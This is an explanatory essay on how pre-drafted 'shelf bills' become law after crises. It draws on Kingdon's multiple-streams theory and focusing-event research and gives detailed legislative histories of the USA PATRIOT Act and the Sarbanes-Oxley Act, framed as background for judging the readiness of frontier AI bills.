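# Bills drafted before a crisis: how Congress has used them after shocks, and how ready the frontier AI bills are

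## How a proposal waits for its moment in Congress

The United States Congress usually takes years to pass a major law, if it passes one at all. After a terrorist attack or a financial collapse, it sometimes takes only weeks, even for a statute hundreds of pages long. The PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, became law about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress can move this quickly partly because much of the material often exists before the shock, in failed bills, agencies' requests to Congress or academic articles.

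A shelf bill is a bill, draft or detailed proposal that exists before a shock and that Congress can take up quickly afterward. Members of Congress have been writing bills on frontier AI (the most capable AI models) since 2023, but none of the major ones had become law by early December 2026. How useful these bills might be in a crisis depends on how shelf bills become law, which political scientists have studied since the 1980s.

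### Three streams and a window

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which examines why officials take up some subjects and neglect others. Kingdon borrowed a 1972 model from Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who described organizations as "garbage cans" in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision move more or less independently. In passages collected in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon writes that people work on solutions because it serves their jobs or departments, not necessarily because anyone has asked for an answer.

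Kingdon applied the idea to the federal government and reduced it to three streams. The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of the proposals that specialists are working on. The politics stream consists of the partisan makeup of government, pressure from interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. Major change becomes possible when the streams meet in a policy window, a short period when officials are paying attention to a problem, a solution is available and the politics allow Congress to enact it.

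Cairney and Jones (2016) explain in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* that attention can jump to a new problem overnight, whereas a workable solution takes years. Kingdon called this slow process "softening up". Congressional staff, academics, budget officials and interest-group analysts try ideas out on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings. They draft a proposal, hear the objections, amend it and present it again. The proposals that last tend to be technically feasible, to fit the values of the specialists involved and to have a tolerable cost. On this view, introducing a bill with no chance of passing may still be useful, because it helps make the idea familiar.

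Someone then has to connect the familiar idea to the current problem. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that invests time and reputation in a proposal and looks for a chance to have it adopted. Kingdon wrote that such people "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). The political scientist Paul Cairney argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2017) that they need a solution ready because it is too late to produce a new one once attention has suddenly shifted to a problem. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, because he did not think they could create their own opportunities.

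Windows also close, and SuperSummary's study guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* lists several of Kingdon's reasons: participants may feel that they have dealt with the issue, they may fail to get any action, or the events that opened the window may pass. Most windows close before anyone has used them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016).

The economist Milton Friedman made the argument more bluntly two years before Kingdon, in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. Friedman wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that when it comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". In the same passage, reprinted in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), he said the job of people like him was to develop alternatives and keep them available until they become politically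 possible. Friedman was advising allies on strategy, and he did not count the crises that changed nothing.

From 1976 to 1979, Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who dealt with health and transportation policy. He also drew on 23 case studies, government documents, party platforms and press coverage. This is good evidence of how insiders thought proposals became ready, but it covers one country, one period and two policy areas, and it doesn't measure how often well-prepared proposals succeed or unprepared ones fail. Kingdon was also explaining how subjects reach the agenda, not how Congress takes its final votes. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats agenda setting and adoption as separate phases, with adoption complete only when government has selected one idea among its competitors and formally made it policy.

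Later researchers have used the framework widely but not always carefully. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but only 334 that applied it. They also report a common criticism that scholars do not define and measure its concepts consistently. Cairney and Jones point out that a researcher can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and produce a publishable case study without testing any hypothesis. Because the framework can be made to fit almost any case afterwards, it is a weak guide to which proposal will succeed next.

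Scholars also disagree about how much softening up a proposal needs. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who developed the rival theory of punctuated equilibrium, describe long periods of stability broken by sudden, large changes. In their account, a radical idea can win without years of preparation if it reaches decision-makers who have little commitment to the existing policy. If they are right, the time a proposal spends waiting matters less than Kingdon supposed, at least in some cases. Cairney and Jones think the two theories are compatible as different ways to interpret events. For a long statute, the practical difference may be small, since someone still has to draft even an unfamiliar idea as law.

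### Which shocks open windows

Kingdon wrote that problems need "a little push" to get officials' attention. The push might be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studied the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, later argued that this conception was too broad (Birkland (2018)). Most students of disaster policy use Birkland's 1997 definition of a focusing event. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

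The definition excludes some very large crises. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, concluded that COVID-19 did not qualify, although it profoundly affected the agenda of Congress. The pandemic was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, and it was not confined to one place. In practice the distinction is not always clear, because when cases of a disease mount quickly, as in the 2009 swine flu pandemic or the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the effect on government can be much like that of a sudden disaster.

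Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. Severity helps, and so does suddenness, since officials can more easily present an unforeseeable event as bad luck than as their own failure. Much also depends on how advocates frame what went wrong and on which agencies and laws already cover the subject. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which one-off events tended not to open policy windows, which opened only as experience of the same problem accumulated.

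Attention does not guarantee a law either. School shootings in the United States regularly dominate the agenda but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the conflict, in which rival advocates fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem and its remedy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long legislative deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Even when Congress acts, the new law may do little more than add money to existing programs. And if people prepare solutions before they know the problem, the most readily available bill may address a different problem from the one the disaster exposed.

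### From an idea to a law

A proposal has to go through a specific procedure while Kingdon's window is open. Anyone can have the idea for a federal law, but only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. Members usually take the idea first to their chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan attorneys help put it into statutory language, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Some sponsors then publish a discussion draft, which is bill text released for comment without being formally introduced, so it has no bill number.

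An introduced bill gets a number and normally goes to the committee responsible for its subject. Many bills go no further, because committees receive far more than they can pursue and the chair decides which get attention. The committee may hold hearings, but the more important step is the markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on changes to the text. The chair chooses that text, which can be a bill already before the committee or a new draft. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to approve the result. If a majority approves it, the committee sends the bill to the full chamber, often with a document that explains its provisions and estimates its cost. The bill is then called a reported bill.

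A bill reported by a committee is not guaranteed a floor vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control the schedule. They bring up most bills under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority to pass the bill. For most other bills, the House first adopts a special rule that sets the terms of debate, and the bill can then pass by a simple majority.

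The Senate is slower, because its rules give a simple majority no way to end debate on a bill. Supporters who want a final vote must file a cloture motion with 16 signatures, wait two days of session, win three-fifths of the Senate (usually 60 votes) and then allow up to 30 more hours of consideration. They may have to do this once to take the bill up and again to finish it. The alternative is unanimous consent, which lets the Senate bring up a bill at once or limit debate on it if no senator objects. When a senator warns the leader of an objection in advance and the leader therefore does not make the request, senators say the bill is under a hold.

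Both chambers must pass the same text. Often the second chamber accepts what the first has passed. Otherwise the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee of members from both chambers to negotiate a compromise, which neither chamber can amend. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress rarely overrides a veto.

Congress can skip many of these steps. A committee can report a bill without a hearing, a bill can reach the floor without a committee's approval, and no conference is needed if the second chamber passes the first one's text unchanged. The Constitution does require both chambers to pass identical text and present it to the president. How fast Congress acts after a shock therefore depends mostly on whether the people who could delay a bill choose not to, and they can make that choice sooner if they already have a specific text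 to consider.

A proposal can also become law as part of a larger bill, without ever getting a vote of its own. Members can attach its text to a legislative vehicle, which is a bill that is already moving, such as the annual defense authorization. In most circumstances, Senate amendments don't have to concern the subject of the bill. House rules do require a connection, though a special rule can waive the requirement.

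Two kinds of clause, preemption and sunset, often decide whether members will accept a bill in a hurry. A preemption clause makes a federal law override state laws on the same matter. A broad one overrides state rules that may be stricter than the federal ones, while a narrow one, or an express promise to leave state law alone, lets states go further. Industry often wants broad preemption and state governments often want room to go further, so a dispute over one paragraph can hold up a whole bill. A sunset clause makes a provision expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. Members who doubt a measure can then vote for it as a temporary one, but its supporters may have to win the argument again later.

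### Three grades of shelf bill

Proposals that predate a crisis differ greatly in how much work remains. The least advanced are ideas set out in an article, report or speech that identifies a problem and a remedy but contains no statutory language. Ideas can be influential, and they take little effort to keep in circulation. After a shock, though, someone still has to decide whom the law covers, which agency enforces it, and with what powers and penalties, while attention is already fading.

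The next grade is draft text, which includes discussion drafts and introduced bills that no committee has marked up. A member can introduce a bill without the agreement of any committee chair or party leader, so an introduced bill belongs in this grade even though its number and cosponsors make it look more official. Opponents may not yet have had any reason to read text in this grade closely.

A reported bill is one that a committee has amended and a majority of its members have voted for. Its sponsors know what the objections are and have addressed some of them. The Senate Banking Committee had already approved its corporate accounting bill, which became the core of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when the collapse of the telephone company WorldCom revived it in 2002. The grade reflects only how far a bill has advanced, and a reported bill can still be badly designed or give duties to an agency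 that has no staff to carry them out.

The highest grade is the only one that expires. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end of it dies (Library of Congress, 2020). In December 2010, with the 111th Congress about to adjourn, Senator Bingaman's office told constituents in *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010) that even bills that had passed out of committee would be dead unless members reintroduced them. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text the next day under a new number, but the old committee vote no longer counts, and the new committee may have a different chair.

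## The PATRIOT Act: surveillance and banking provisions that had failed before

Many observers in 2001 described the USA PATRIOT Act as a collection of extreme proposals that had already failed repeatedly, according to *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (History News Network, 2005), a letter by a New York Law School professor. The description is less accurate for the banking provisions, which drew on a bill that a House committee had approved 31–1, and for several of the most disputed surveillance clauses, which negotiators wrote only after the attacks.

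### From the first amendment to signature

The Senate acted before the administration had sent it a proposal. On September 13, two days after the attacks, it attached the Combating Terrorism Act to a spending bill after about 30 minutes of debate. Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, was the only senator to object, and wanted more time to study the text, according to Wong's *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (2005).

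Attorney General John Ashcroft brought the Justice Department's draft to a meeting at the Capitol on September 19, where Leahy handed over a rival outline. Leahy later described the negotiations in a floor statement in the Congressional Record's *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001* (2001). Ashcroft answered the committee's questions for an hour and three quarters on September 25, and a subcommittee held a hearing on civil liberties on October 3. The next day, Leahy and the leaders of both parties introduced the negotiated bill, S. 1510. They kept it out of committee to save time, so it never had a markup.

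The Senate passed S. 1510 by 96–1 on October 11. The House Judiciary Committee had approved its own bill, H.R. 2975, but on October 12 the House replaced that text with a compromise and passed it. The two chambers then resolved their differences in a new bill, H.R. 3162 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The House passed it 357–66 on October 24, the Senate passed it 98–1 the next day, and President George W. Bush signed it on October 26, 45 days after the attacks.

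### Wiretaps

In a criminal case, federal investigators need a judge's order to listen to someone's calls, and they can get one only for crimes listed in the wiretap statute. The usual order covers a particular telephone, while a roving (or multipoint) wiretap follows the suspect from one telephone to another. Congress first authorized roving wiretaps in 1986, but investigators had to show that the suspect was changing phones with the intent to escape surveillance, which is hard to prove.

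The FBI wanted an easier test, and after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in April 1995, the Senate voted 77–19 to add one to its antiterrorism bill, as Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 236* records. House and Senate negotiators removed it before the bill became law in 1996. Conservative Republicans led by Representative Bob Barr of Georgia had blocked it, according to RCR Wireless' *More Debate Expected on Digital Wiretap Funding, Antiterrorism*.

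The negotiators also dropped a simpler provision that would have added terrorism offenses to the list of crimes that can justify a wiretap. Senator Robert Byrd protested in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report to Accompany S. 735* (1996) that the FBI could tap the phone of someone suspected of bribing a bank officer but not of someone who might be about to release poison gas in the New York subway. Orrin Hatch, the Utah Republican defending the bill on the floor, blamed the House. In the Congressional Record's *Terrorism Prevention Act* (1996), he said that some conservatives had turned against wiretapping after the deadly federal sieges at Waco and Ruby Ridge, and that the whole bill would fail if the Senate restored the clause. He also thought prosecutors could nearly always get a wiretap some other way.

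Congress had already eased the test for roving wiretaps in criminal cases in 1998, so the PATRIOT Act's section on roving wiretaps was not the 1996 provision revived. Negotiators added the 1998 change to the annual intelligence authorization two months after the bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. In *House Passes Roving Wiretaps, Expanding Federal Surveillance Powers* (1998), the civil liberties group CDT objected that they had added it behind closed doors, after the full House had rejected the idea in the previous Congress. Representative Bill McCollum called it a very minor change in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 3694, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999* (1998), because it only let a judge infer from the circumstances that a suspect was evading surveillance.

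Section 206 of the PATRIOT Act extended roving wiretaps to foreign intelligence investigations, where a special court issues orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Leahy, the main Senate sponsor of the 1986 law, agreed to this early with Ashcroft and then accepted the administration's wording. That wording requires the court to find that the target's actions could keep investigators from identifying the phone to be tapped, a test similar to the one Congress had adopted in 1998. The section therefore drew more on existing criminal law than on the provision that failed in 1996.

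The list of crimes that can justify a wiretap is a clearer case of revival. In April 1996, Senator Joe Biden moved to send the antiterrorism bill back to the negotiators so they could restore the missing offenses. Four of those offenses, including the use of weapons of mass destruction and material support for terrorists, are in the text of section 201 that the Department of Justice later published. The language needed little work, because opponents in 1996 had objected to more wiretapping of any kind, and few members still did after September 11. Leahy reminded the Senate that in 1995 both Hatch and Ashcroft, then a senator, had opposed an amendment to allow emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases.

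### Pen registers

A pen register records the numbers a telephone dials, and a trap-and-trace device records where incoming calls come from. Because neither is supposed to capture what people say, the legal standard is much lower than for a wiretap. If a prosecutor certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation, the judge must issue the order.

By the late 1990s the statute no longer fit the technology. It referred to a device attached to a telephone line, and an order was valid only in the district of the court that issued it. In a statement in the Congressional Record, Leahy gives the example of a hacker who broke into Defense Department computers in 1996 through a computer at Harvard. Investigators got an order for the local phone company, which could tell them only that the calls were arriving from MCI, a long-distance carrier. By the time they applied for an order for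 MCI, the hacker had disconnected.

Leahy and the Justice Department both wanted to update the law, but in different ways. Leahy introduced bills in 1998 (with Ashcroft), in 1999 and in April 2000. The last of these, S. 2430, would have made one order valid nationwide and extended it to computer communications. It would also have let judges review the government's applications instead of just approving them. The Clinton administration supported such a review in 2000, and the House Judiciary Committee proposed a stricter version that October, in H.R. 5018. None of these proposals became law. Leahy's account suggests the sides still disagreed about how far the new wording should reach, because the FBI and the department wanted broad, undefined terms that might cover the content of messages as well as their addresses.

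Section 216 of the PATRIOT Act made orders valid nationwide and extended them to the internet, but it left out the judicial review, which the Bush administration had rejected. The administration also refused to define "routing" and "addressing", its terms for the internet data that investigators could collect, although it agreed to exclude content expressly. Congress can enact only part of a shelf bill. Leahy had spent three years pairing a wider power with a check on it, but in October 2001 the administration had enough leverage to get the power alone.

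### Money laundering

The Act's third title, on money laundering, drew on drafts that had advanced further in Congress. Representative Jim Leach of Iowa, who chaired the House Banking Committee, brought one bill to the House floor in 1998, as the Congressional Record's *Money Laundering Deterrence Act of 1998* (1998) shows. He introduced another, H.R. 3886, in March 2000, and the committee approved it 31–1 that June, the last action listed in U.S. Congress' *Bill Summary & Status for the 106th Congress* (2000).

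Senator Carl Levin of Michigan introduced S. 1371, the *Money Laundering Abatement Act*, on August 3, 2001, less than six weeks before the attacks. Its cosponsors included the Republicans Jon Kyl and Mike DeWine. The bill would have tightened safeguards in private banking, which serves wealthy clients, and in correspondent banking, in which an American bank holds an account for a foreign bank and so gives that bank's customers access to the US financial system.

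Resistance to giving banks more duties to monitor their customers may well have kept H.R. 3886 from going further. In 1999 regulators had withdrawn a proposed rule that would have added such duties, after receiving an unprecedented number of comments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering*. Opposition in Leach's own committee cannot explain the bill's failure.

After September 11, supporters could present the same controls as a way to cut off terrorists' money, which in Kingdon's terms attached a ready solution to a new problem. The stated purpose of Levin's bill had been to combat money laundering and protect the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *International Money Laundering Abatement and Anti-Terrorist Financing Act of 2001* explains that the enacted title's findings and purposes relate money laundering to the financing of global terrorism.

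Congress did more than copy the older bills. The final text combined parts of S. 1510, H.R. 2975 and H.R. 3004, a separate House bill on money laundering. The Congressional Research Service found that it also contained provisions with no counterpart in any earlier bill.

### What Congress and the administration wrote after the attacks

Leahy cited no earlier bill for some of the most aggressive requests in the Justice Department's draft. One would have let the attorney general detain any foreign national indefinitely by certifying a suspicion of links to terrorism. The negotiated version required the department to bring an immigration or criminal charge within seven days and let a court review the certification. Another request would have created a category of "Federal terrorism offenses", covering more than 40 crimes, with penalties of up to life in prison. Leahy read it as covering a teenager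 who recklessly damaged NASA's website by spamming it. The negotiators shortened the list and tied the heaviest penalties to offenses that caused death.

FISA had allowed secret surveillance only if "the purpose" was to obtain foreign intelligence. The department's draft changed this to "a purpose", which would have let criminal investigators use FISA's looser rules as long as they also had some intelligence aim. At a hearing on September 25, Senator Dianne Feinstein suggested "a significant purpose" to Ashcroft, and that phrase became law in section 218.

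Other sections of the draft went well beyond their precedents. Two federal appeals courts had allowed police to search a home and tell the owner later, normally within seven days, if they took nothing. The department asked for delays of up to 90 days and permission to seize property. The section as enacted requires notice within a reasonable time and forbids seizures unless the government shows they are necessary.

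The Justice Department reversed its position on sharing wiretap information with intelligence agencies. In 2000, under President Clinton, it opposed a sharing proposal by Senators Kyl and Feinstein as unnecessary and possibly harmful to prosecutions. The Senate passed a milder version that year, but the House did not act on it. In 2001 the department asked for much wider sharing.

Senators also used the bill to advance unrelated or loosely related proposals. Leahy added large parts of a crime victims' bill and a counterterrorism fund from a bill introduced in August, and the section on biological weapons borrowed from an earlier bill by Biden. The Senate text also included Leahy's revision of the ethics rules for federal prosecutors, but the final law omits it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2001) notes.

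Much of the Act drew on earlier proposals, but the claim that all of it was written beforehand is wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002) legal analysis, the Act grew out of the Justice Department's draft, to which Congress made "substantial modifications and additions". The earlier proposals helped most where they had already settled a technical question, such as how to make one pen-register order work nationwide. They helped much less with the limits on each power, which took up most of the negotiators' time.

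### The sunset bargain

The House committee wanted some of the surveillance powers to expire, but the Senate bill had no sunset clause. House Republican leaders and administration officials brokered the October 12 compromise by adding a few major House provisions, including the sunset, to the Senate's text, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Description of the latest version of the PATRIOT Act* (2001). The final law set the expiration date at December 31, 2005.

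The clause let doubtful members support the bill while the country was frightened and still expect a second vote in four years, when the government would have to show how it had used the powers. Nobody knows how many of the 357 House votes depended on the clause, because the House never voted on a version of the final bill without it.

The sunset covered only some of the provisions that members had fought over. The expanded wiretap list and the roving wiretaps for foreign intelligence were temporary, but the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* lists the internet pen registers and the delayed-notice searches among the permanent sections. The House committee had removed the delayed-notice provision from its own bill.

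### Whether anyone had time to read it

The complaint that members could not read the bill is well founded for the House vote of October 12. The Senate had passed its version the night before, and the House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2975* (2001), which set the terms of debate, is dated the day of the vote. Most House Democrats did not get a copy of the bill until shortly before voting, according to the letter published by History News Network. Members also had little time to study the final bill. Its sponsor introduced it on October 23, and the House passed it the next day under suspension of the rules, which limited debate and barred amendments. Members who had followed the committee's work had some help with the October 12 text, since most of its core provisions were very similar or identical to those in the committee's bill.

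The most detailed insider account is "Seven Weeks" (2004), a law review article by Beryl Howell, who worked for Leahy. According to Wong's summary, Howell says the administration repeatedly demanded that the bill pass without debate or revision, and Senate leaders of both parties wanted no changes on the floor. Only Russ Feingold of Wisconsin could offer amendments. Howell also reports that the administration avoided a formal conference committee because it feared that the members leading one might endanger the bill. Wong goes further and calls the Act entirely the administration's creation, which is hard to reconcile with the changes to detention, searches and the FISA test.

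Rudolph Giuliani, New York's mayor at the time of the attacks, later defended the process, saying the Act had passed after "six weeks of intense scrutiny and debate". Leahy also defended it, saying the negotiators worked "around the clock" for two weeks, and his floor statement goes through the department's draft section by section to show what they narrowed. The Association of College & Research Libraries' *Washington Hotline* nevertheless described the result as "only modestly changed" from Ashcroft's proposal. Leahy's account is compatible with that description, because the department got most of the powers it asked for, but often with conditions that its draft had lacked.

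Only a few people scrutinized the bill, and they did not always prevail. On September 30 the administration agreed to let courts supervise the sharing of wiretap and grand jury information, and to drop a clause overriding any law that restricted the sharing of foreign intelligence. It backed out of both agreements within two days. The clause stayed in the bill, and Leahy told the Senate that even the administration, which had written it, could not fully explain its scope.

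## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act: a committee bill revived by WorldCom's collapse

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 governs the accounting and auditing of companies that sell shares to the public. Two corporate scandals led to it. After the energy company Enron collapsed, a Senate committee spent months on a bill that seemed unlikely to pass. WorldCom's accounting scandal broke a week after the committee approved the bill, which became law five weeks later. Senators in July 2002 already had a text that a committee had amended and approved, whereas the PATRIOT Act's negotiators had to assemble theirs after the attacks.

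### From Enron to the president's signature

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, soon after restating its past earnings. Suspicion also fell on its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The Senate Banking Committee, under its Democratic chairman, Paul Sarbanes of Maryland, held ten hearings between February 12 and March 21, 2002. *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), the committee's report on its bill, lists witnesses including five former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, and three of its former chief accountants.

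The House moved faster than the Senate. Michael Oxley, the Ohio Republican who chaired the Financial Services Committee, had a milder bill, H.R. 3763, ready in February, and the House passed it 334–90 on April 24 after one day of debate. Democrats had first offered a stricter substitute, which lost 202–219, but many of them then voted for Oxley's bill. The Yale law professor Romano (2005) suggests in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* that they did not want to explain a vote against it during an election campaign.

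Sarbanes's committee approved its own bill, S. 2673, by a vote of 17–4 on June 18, with six of the ten Republicans in favor. On June 25 WorldCom disclosed that it had misstated about $3.8 billion in expenses. The Senate took up the bill on July 8 and passed it 97–0 a week later, substituting its text for Oxley's in H.R. 3763. The enacted law therefore kept the House bill's number, though it replaced most of that bill's contents.

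A conference committee finished its work on July 24, three days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy. The next day the Senate allowed two hours of debate (Congressional Record, 2002) and approved the committee's version 99–0 (Voteview, *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*, 2002). The House vote was nearly unanimous. President Bush signed the Act on July 30. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* (2002) notes that some people described it as the most important securities law since those of 1933 and 1934.

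### Why the bill was in trouble before WorldCom

Democrats controlled the Senate by a single vote, so a bill that only they supported had little chance on the floor. Sarbanes needed until the end of May to satisfy even the committee's Democrats, and he had to drop a provision on how companies account for stock options to do it. Republicans prepared 123 amendments. Phil Gramm of Texas, the senior Republican on the committee and an opponent of tighter regulation of accountants, wrote 77 of them. The accounting profession preferred the House bill.

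The deadlock ended when Sarbanes made a deal with Michael Enzi of Wyoming, the Senate's only certified public accountant and the sponsor of a rival Republican bill. Sarbanes agreed that two of the five members of a proposed audit oversight board could be accountants, and Enzi's support brought over other Republicans. By June 18 Sarbanes had a finished text and a bipartisan committee majority, but no promise of a prompt floor vote. The majority leader, Tom Daschle, could offer only to try for one after the August recess. Opponents were already saying that Enron no longer moved people.

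After WorldCom's disclosure, Daschle moved the vote up to July and predicted that 80 senators would support the bill. Gramm did not try to stop it. Jon Corzine, a New Jersey Democrat on the committee, said the bill would have lost momentum without WorldCom and the other scandals that followed Enron.

Romano describes several pressures building at once. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, fell to its low on July 23, more than a third below its level a year earlier. Midterm elections were four months away, and Republicans feared that voters would think them soft on corporate crime. From January to July, 471 of the 613 business stories on the main television networks' evening news concerned corporate scandals, compared with 52 of 489 in the same months of 2001. Accountants effectively stopped lobbying. Other businesses were divided. The Business Roundtable, which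 represents large corporations, supported the Senate bill, while the US Chamber of Commerce, which has many small members, opposed it.

Republican leaders then helped speed up the bill. Gramm urged colleagues to vote for it so that it would reach the conference committee, where they hoped to recover much of the House version. But with WorldCom in bankruptcy and share prices still falling, House Republicans on the committee accepted the Senate bill with few changes, which Richard Gephardt, the House Democratic leader, called "an unconditional surrender".

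### How the three versions differed

The table draws on *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Jickling, 2002), which compares the final law with the versions the House and Senate passed.

| Subject | House bill, April 24 | Senate bill, July 15 | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit oversight board | Up to four of five members could be accountants; could enforce professional standards but not set them | At most two of five members could be accountants; could set standards, inspect firms and punish them; firms had to register | As in the Senate bill |
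| Auditor independence | SEC would add two services to those that auditors could not sell to audit clients | Statute banned a list of services; lead audit partner had to change after five years | As in the Senate bill, with rotation of the reviewing partner too |
| Executive certification | None | Chief executive and chief financial officer had to certify financial statements; criminal penalties for false certification | Similar, but dependent on what the officers knew |
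| Internal controls | None | Executives had to assess the company's controls and certify that they were adequate | As in the Senate bill |
| Criminal penalties | No longer sentences; a separate House bill of July 16 raised several maximums from 5 years to 20 or 25 | Raised the same maximums from 5 years to 10 | The longer sentences from the separate House bill |

The House and Senate bills differed most on the oversight board. The House bill left the board's organization to the SEC, while the Senate bill set out its membership, powers and funding in detail. Much of the Senate design came from S. 2004, an earlier bill by Corzine and Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, and from Enzi's committee amendment. The accounting profession had financed its own Public Oversight Board since 1977, but that board voted in January 2002 to disband. Twenty witnesses told the Senate committee that a stronger board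 was necessary.

The committee had also planned how to start the new board. Its bill gave the SEC three months to appoint the members, who would have six months to prepare the board to operate. Accounting firms would have another six months to register, after which unregistered firms could not audit public companies. Fees on public companies would pay for most of the board's work. The final act authorized $776 million for the SEC in 2003, although the administration had requested $469 million.

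Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep accurate records and prevent fraud. Section 404 requires management to report on how well they work and an outside auditor to attest to the report. Critics say this became the costliest part of the Act. The committee had already included a section 404 on management's assessment of internal controls in the bill it approved before WorldCom's disclosure, so the section was not a product of the rush in July.

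### The dispute over auditors in 2000

American law requires a public company to hire an independent accounting firm to audit its accounts, but the company chooses and pays the firm. In the 1990s the largest accounting firms increasingly sold consulting to the companies they audited. The Senate Banking Committee reported that consulting had grown from 22 to 50 percent of their average revenue between 1988 and 1999, while auditing and accounting had shrunk from 55 to 31 percent. This raised the worry that an auditor might overlook doubtful accounts to keep a profitable consulting contract.

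Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993, wanted auditors to stop selling consulting to audit clients. At his request, the profession's oversight board appointed a Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which reviewed 126 audits. In 37 of them, the auditor had also sold the client services other than tax work. The panel found no case in which this had harmed the audit, and thought it had helped in about a quarter of the 37. The SEC proposed restrictions anyway in July 2000, writing that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear".

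Harvey Pitt, then a lawyer for the accounting profession, helped organize opposition from members of both parties. The Clinton administration was about to leave office, and in November 2000 Levitt settled for less. Companies would have to disclose what they paid their auditors, and the SEC would ban auditors from providing nine services to their clients. SEC guidelines or professional rules already restricted seven of them. Levitt failed to get full bans on designing clients' financial information systems and on doing their internal audits.

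By 2002 Pitt was chairman of the SEC, and the House bill followed his approach. It added the two missing services to the SEC's existing rule, which the profession no longer resisted. Levitt and Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, advised the Democrats, who wanted stricter limits. The Senate committee considered banning all consulting for audit clients but settled on putting a list of banned services in the statute and letting the new board add to it. Auditors could still do tax work if the client's audit committee (the directors who supervise its accounts) approved it in advance.

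Romano calls Levitt "a textbook policy entrepreneur", and the case fits Kingdon's account well. Levitt had expertise, political allies and a worked-out proposal that had already been through a public fight. Some former opponents later changed their minds. Senator Jim Bunning of Kentucky, who in 2000 had urged Levitt to slow down, told a 2002 hearing that Congress should write the separation of auditing and consulting into law. Putting the ban in a statute made it harder for a later SEC chairman to weaken, but also harder to correct if it proved to be a mistake.

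### What senators added on the floor

The committee bill contained few of the criminal provisions that later dominated the Senate debate, because the Judiciary Committee had jurisdiction over those. In July, Patrick Leahy, the chairman of that committee, offered an amendment that increased penalties for fraud and for destroying documents, and protected employees who reported misconduct. It also extended the time limits for defrauded investors to sue, from one year to two after discovering a fraud and from three years to five after it occurred. Another amendment, by Joe Biden and Orrin Hatch, added criminal penalties for executives who certify false reports.

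Many Republicans disliked the longer deadline for lawsuits, which reopened a dispute from 1995. Gramm's move to separate the deadline from the popular criminal penalties endangered the whole bill. The two parties then agreed to clarify the wording and hold a cloture vote. Cloture also disposed of many unrelated proposals. At one point 36 Republicans were waiting to offer amendments, and Democrats had 58 amendments, including some on bankruptcy and the federal courts.

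The ban on company loans to executives received almost no consideration. Enron, WorldCom and other companies in the news had lent large sums to their top managers, but the committee had decided only to require disclosure, because some witnesses had defended certain loans. At the hearings Sarbanes had asked six witnesses about executive loans, and only one, former senator Howard Metzenbaum, favored a ban. Sarbanes explained the committee's choice to the Senate on July 8. The next day President Bush called on corporate boards to prevent such loans. On July 12 Charles Schumer of New York offered a ban in place of the disclosure rule, and the Senate adopted it by unanimous consent, without discussion.

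### Romano's case against the Act

Romano argues that Congress used Enron's failure to enact remedies that reformers had long promoted, although the remedies had little to do with the failure and research did not support them. The criticism covers fully independent audit committees, the ban on consulting for audit clients, the ban on executive loans, and executive certification, but not the oversight board.

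Romano collected 16 studies of whether companies did better, or had fewer accounting problems, when every member of the audit committee was independent of management. Ten found no benefit, one had inconsistent results, and five found a benefit, though Romano considered three of those five unreliable. A few studies suggested that financial expertise mattered more than full independence, yet the Act only requires companies to disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert.

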